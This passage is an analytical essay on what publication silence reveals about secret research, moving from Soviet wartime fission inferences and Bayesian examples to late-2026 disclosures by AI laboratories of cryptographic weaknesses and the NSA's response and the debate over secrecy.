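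But the secrecy was also a clue to the work it was meant to hide. Georgy Flyorov had helped discover that uranium nuclei occasionally split by themselves, and the *Physical Review* had printed a note about it in 1940. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he went to the university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no responses, and noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. In April he wrote to Stalin that the silence was evidence of intense secret work and that the Soviet Union should start its own.

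Flyorov correctly inferred from the missing papers that the Americans were working on a bomb, but he could not learn from the gap how they meant to build it or how far they had got. Soviet spies could learn more, and had passed on British findings about the bomb in 1941, so it is unclear how much his letter contributed when Stalin approved a research project in September 1942. German physicists could notice the same gap in the journals, yet those whom the British interned in 1945 had believed they were ahead and were astonished by the news of Hiroshima.

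### Calculating what a silence means

Silence is evidence that a research group is hiding a result only if groups that are hiding results are more likely to be silent than groups that are not. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a group is hiding a breakthrough. Suppose also that a group has a 90% chance of publishing nothing important in a given year if it is hiding one, and a 30% chance if it is not.

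Among 1,000 such groups, 100 would have a breakthrough to hide, and 90 of those would have a quiet year. So would 270 of the other 900. Of the 360 quiet groups, 90 would be hiding a breakthrough, so a quiet year raises the probability from 10% to 25%. That is grounds for suspicion, but three out of four quiet groups would be hiding nothing.

The answer depends heavily on how often groups go quiet for ordinary reasons.

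| Chance of a quiet year if hiding a breakthrough | Chance if not | Probability of a hidden breakthrough after a quiet year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 90% | 7% |

In the third row, ordinary delay makes silence equally likely whether or not a group has a secret, so outsiders learn nothing from it. In the last row, groups with a secret keep publishing minor papers to look normal, so silence is slight evidence that a group has no secret.

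Flyorov's evidence resembled the first row, since papers had almost stopped appearing in two countries at once in a field that had produced nearly 100 in a year. Many physicists had left their usual research to work on radar, but this innocent explanation fits the disappearance of individual authors better than that of a whole subject.

A second quiet year usually provides less evidence than the first. If the two years were independent, the probability in the example would rise from 25% to 50%. But a group that has lost its best researcher, or whose lawyers have become nervous, will probably be quiet in both years.

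### Ivezic's prediction of a blackout

In *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, Marin Ivezic predicts that papers on quantum code-breaking will stop appearing while progress continues. A CRQC, or cryptographically relevant quantum computer, is one able to break real encryption. Within a few years at most, he thinks, outsiders will no longer be able to judge from published research how close anyone is to building one.

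Ivezic starts from the two resource estimates of March 2026. Both teams explained why they were publishing at all, which no one had done for earlier estimates, and he takes this as a sign that publication is no longer automatic. He then considers how institutions will interpret the failure of Google's partial disclosure. Gidney took it as a reason to publish openly, but Ivezic expects company lawyers and security officials to conclude that a laboratory that says nothing gives rivals none of the clues that gave Google's circuits away. On this view, full openness and full silence can both last, but partial disclosure leads laboratories to say less next time.

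Governments can also discourage publication through export controls and private requests, and Ivezic points out that IBM complied with one such request for sixteen years. He adds that China has long kept more of its work hidden. Analysts have suggested that Chinese publications trail the country's real abilities by 18 to 24 months, but he could not verify that figure.

Nobody would announce a move away from open publication, but outsiders would see fewer estimates and longer gaps between a company's milestones and the evidence for them. Ivezic observes that a laboratory with no result and one that is not allowed to discuss its result leave the same published record.

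Ivezic has a commercial interest in this argument. He founded Applied Quantum, a consultancy that helps organisations prepare for quantum threats, and clients who believe the danger is invisible have less reason to delay hiring a consultancy. His starting point was a rumour that at least two companies were withholding results, but he calls it corridor talk and does not rely on it.

Part of his advice goes further than his reasoning supports. He tells readers not to mistake a future lull for a stall and to "read it the other way". But if idle and secretive laboratories really look the same, a lull is no evidence of progress either. His conclusion that organisations should migrate by a fixed date, whatever the journals contain, is easier to defend.

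The quantum papers had not stopped by the end of 2026. Alice & Bob published its three-day estimate in October, and researchers went on posting complete circuits for attacks on elliptic curves. Companies that need investors also have a strong reason to announce their successes. The largest known silence of the year concerned attacks that AI models had found, a subject Ivezic had not been discussing.

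### Procurement, hiring and deadlines

If papers become less informative, monitors can look at what a secret project has to buy. Szilard did this in 1939, when he drafted Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. That was a reasonable warning sign, and Germany did have a uranium project, but it never came close to a bomb.

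For quantum computers, Ivezic suggests watching orders for lasers and refrigeration equipment, chip-making capacity, new buildings and hiring. Outsiders can learn from these roughly how large a machine someone is trying to build, but much less about how well it works. Ivezic thinks the main remaining obstacles are in error correction and control software, which engineers can improve on machines they already own. Oratomic warned that progress "may not be externally visible". Gidney's tenfold improvement to the elliptic-curve attack needed no new hardware, so even a complete record of equipment shipments to Google would not have revealed it.

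Hiring is also an ambiguous signal, because a company that recruits cryptographers may be planning an attack, replacing its own encryption or selling advice. The signal weakens as AI models do more of the research, since a laboratory can then expand a project without hiring anyone.

Ivezic also expects the price of insurance against cryptographic failures to be informative. But insurers mostly read the same papers as everyone else, so a rise in premiums may only reflect the published estimates. Google's researchers say the first sign of a code-breaking machine could be stolen cryptocurrency, which would be convincing evidence but would come too late to protect the victim.

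Official deadlines are more useful, because the people who set them may know things they cannot publish. Google announced its 2029 migration date before it released the estimate for elliptic curves. But a deadline also reflects budgets, the age of equipment and how quickly committees work. In 2015 the NSA told its suppliers to prepare for post-quantum encryption, and advised those that had not yet moved to elliptic curves against spending heavily on the move. Ivezic considers this advice more informative than any paper published that year. Cryptographers offered many explanations for it at the time, from a secret attack to ordinary caution, and eleven years later they still do not know which was right.

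A deadline can also mislead outsiders who take it as a summary of everything the government knows. On 27 October 2026 NIST published a timetable that would disallow the old public-key algorithms only after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). On 3 December NIST told organisations to speed up aggressively and promised a stricter timetable soon. The October date had lasted 37 days. If later press reports are right, Anthropic had already suspended some code-breaking research that month because of the NSA's concerns.

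### The undisclosed findings of late 2026

Rumours that AI laboratories could break encryption spread on social media during November. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation* that AI's successes in mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made the rumours more credible.

The round-up *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) recalls that Aaronson wrote that the laboratories were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" and predicted that some would break encryption in use. Aaronson later explained that he had refused to lie when readers asked him. Someone known for answering every question honestly cannot keep a secret by declining to answer one. But he had also heard many rumours that he could neither trace nor dismiss, and readers could not tell which of them he believed.

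On the weekend of 28 and 29 November, while people were speculating about the new review group, Elon Musk posted that a few people had told him a laboratory might have broken RSA. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency announced on Monday 30 November that it was examining claims of a break of RSA-2048. Anthropic published its lattice papers the same day, and many people assumed that the papers explained the rumours.

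On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office issued a joint statement revealing that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies' assurance that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to move immediately to post-quantum encryption, and eight technology companies endorsed the call. None of these documents named the weakness.

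Readers had to reconcile an urgent instruction with a reassuring statement, and Bitcoin fell sharply. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. He then retreated to advising them to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*). Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the announcements. Other specialists stressed that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

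NIST's statement of 3 December did little to help. Its assurance about the post-quantum standards concerned the research Anthropic had reported, apparently the lattice papers, and it did not mention the private disclosures.

On Saturday 5 December the two laboratories confirmed that they were the source. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Both companies had originally planned to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption, but now plan to finish by the middle of 2027.

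The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Without the dates, outsiders cannot tell how long the public record had been wrong, or whether one laboratory found its result after hearing about the other's.

### Reading the NSA's list

While the agencies kept the finding secret, engineers tried to infer it from the agencies' instructions. In the fullest attempt, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, which appeared within hours, Valsorda (2026) concluded that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. These include P-256 and Curve25519, which protect most ordinary web connections.

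His main evidence was a list of algorithms that the NSA wanted operators to look for. The list included every elliptic curve except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521, but not RSA. For systems that could not yet use post-quantum signatures, the NSA offered 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a temporary measure, and it even allowed for RSA-2048 in some old equipment. It also accepted a combination of old and new key exchange that it had previously discouraged, apparently because that was the quickest upgrade.

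Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers. A better quantum algorithm would not be an urgent threat without a machine to run it, and the agencies mentioned no advance in quantum hardware.

The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Garrett (2026, *What do we do with keys?*) points out that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm of each type, so leaving out a curve does not imply it is insecure. The agency's older list of approved algorithms already excluded P-256 and included RSA with 3,072-bit keys. A routine reminder to follow that list would therefore have flagged P-256 as well.

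The exception for RSA-2048 is harder to explain as routine, because cryptographers normally rate RSA-2048 as weaker than P-256, and the same passage makes no exception for P-256. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% chance that the hidden attack concerns 256-bit curves, and thinks guidance like this is 90% likely if it does and 45% likely if it does not. The reader should then raise that 50% to 67%, which is enough to justify replacing those curves first, but not to confirm the attack.

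A second clue came from Bruce Schneier, who added to a blog post that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He warned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do. An attack that cut the work from about 2^128 steps to 2^100 would count as a break, even though a million computers, each doing a billion steps a second, would still need about 40 million years to carry it out. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Schneier's source had seen the finding or had read Valsorda's post.

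The NSA could hardly have avoided giving such clues. It had to tell operators what to use in the meantime, and attackers who read that advice could see which algorithms it still trusted and which it did not.

### What the NSA imposed and what it proposed

On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering restrictions on AI research into code-breaking. The report, which The Jerusalem Post reprinted as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, relies on two anonymous sources and distinguishes between what had already happened and what might happen.

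| Measure | Basis | Status on 8 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause in AI-powered cryptography research at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Anonymous sources | Already in effect at the NSA's request, by their account |
| Safeguards against using the companies' models to develop new attacks | Anthropic and OpenAI, on the record | The companies are strengthening them |
| Security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry | Anonymous sources | Proposed |
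| Limits on commercial users' searches for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms | Anonymous sources | Proposed |
| A first look for the NSA at significant findings | Anonymous sources | Proposed |

According to the sources, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. The report does not describe a legal order, and Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the NSA has "already shut down" the research, which goes beyond a pause made on request.

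The latest information makes it less certain that the NSA even asked for a pause. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the agency disputed reports of such a request and said it was not slowing AI. The two accounts may be compatible, because an agency could ask for a narrow pause in code-breaking without slowing AI in general. The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when".

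*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) also cites an Axios report that the laboratories had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption. If that is accurate, the NSA may have been worried about what the laboratories would find next as well as what they had already found. Pausing the research would then hinder monitoring more than withholding a paper does, because nobody, including the NSA, would learn from these companies how much weaker the algorithms really are.

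A clearance requirement would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) describes the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993, with government agencies holding keys to it. Matt Blaze, an outside researcher, examined the design and found a serious flaw in its safeguards. The administration eventually dropped the plan. Under a clearance requirement, an outsider like Blaze might not be allowed to examine such a design.

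### The case for the agencies' silence

Replacing a weak algorithm everywhere takes years, and attackers could spend those years searching for the weakness once they knew where to look. In 2017 researchers announced an attack on widely used encryption hardware but held back the details, and one of Aaronson's readers recalls that someone else worked out the attack within a week. AI models could make such a search faster.

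A hypothetical example shows what the agencies may hope to gain. Suppose attackers would need three years to find the weakness unaided, but only six months if they knew which algorithm to study. If defenders take two years to migrate after a full announcement, they are exposed for eighteen months. If the agencies give only a general warning and defenders migrate just as fast, they finish a year before attackers find the weakness.

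Silence can be better even if it slows defenders down. In this example, defenders given an unexplained warning could take up to four and a half years to migrate before their exposure exceeded eighteen months. This assumes that no attacker has already found the weakness. If one has, each extra year of migration adds a year of exposure.

The agencies were also only partly silent. They told people which protections to install, and the post-quantum standards were ready. An organisation can follow that advice without understanding the attack, much as patients take medicines without understanding their chemistry. Google, Mozilla and the two laboratories sped up their plans after the announcement. Supporters of secrecy can reasonably say that the warning worked on the organisations with the most users.

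### The case against it

Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, thinks the missing information caused much of the panic. He fears an upgrade as large as the one before 2000, when organisations had to correct dates in old software, but without the years of planning and testing. A hurried change can take an important system offline, and for a hospital that may be a more immediate danger than an attack nobody has seen.

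Secrecy also makes it harder to decide what to replace first. An operator who heard Prince's first warning would distrust RSA and P-256 equally. One who believed Musk's rumour might replace RSA with P-256, which would be the wrong move if Valsorda is right. The NSA's guidance would prevent that mistake, but only among people who read it closely and trust the agency. Many cryptographers distrust the NSA because of the backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. Soghoian finds it odd that the NSA became the best source of technical information while NIST, which sets civilian standards, named no algorithms.

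The people who could explain the danger are mostly silent too. As Soghoian understands it, cryptographers who know about the findings have promised secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke. Specialists therefore can't test one another's conclusions in public, which worked so well for the lattice papers. An expert's silence is also hard to interpret, since it could mean either a promise of secrecy or simply that the expert knows nothing.

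The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The argument is against a pause, but it also weakens the case for keeping a weakness secret for long, because a rival laboratory with similar models may find it too. The public had no warning in October and November, so anyone who set up a new system then may have chosen an algorithm that the NSA already wanted to replace.

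Officials could reveal more without publishing the attack. Soghoian wants them to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST speaking publicly for the government. Ivezic wants published criteria for deciding when to release such findings, modelled on the process American agencies use to decide whether to disclose software flaws. Soghoian thinks that process favours secrecy, so copying it might change little unless someone outside the intelligence agencies had real influence over the decision.

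Ivezic also worries that secrecy makes false claims harder to dismiss. Companies have often announced that they could break strong encryption, and critics could dismiss them by asking for the paper. Once everyone knows that serious laboratories withhold their best results, a fraud can say that the government has forbidden publication. The German agency had to spend time on a claim about RSA-2048 in a week when nobody could rule it out from the published record.

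He proposes asking for a demonstration instead of a method. Someone who can break RSA-2048 can factor a public challenge number of that size, and anyone can check the answer with one multiplication. Someone who can break an elliptic curve can forge a signature for someone else's key. This test would expose most frauds, but it works only for attacks that are already practical. A laboratory that had reduced the work of breaking P-256 to 2^100 steps would have made an important discovery but still could not forge a signature.
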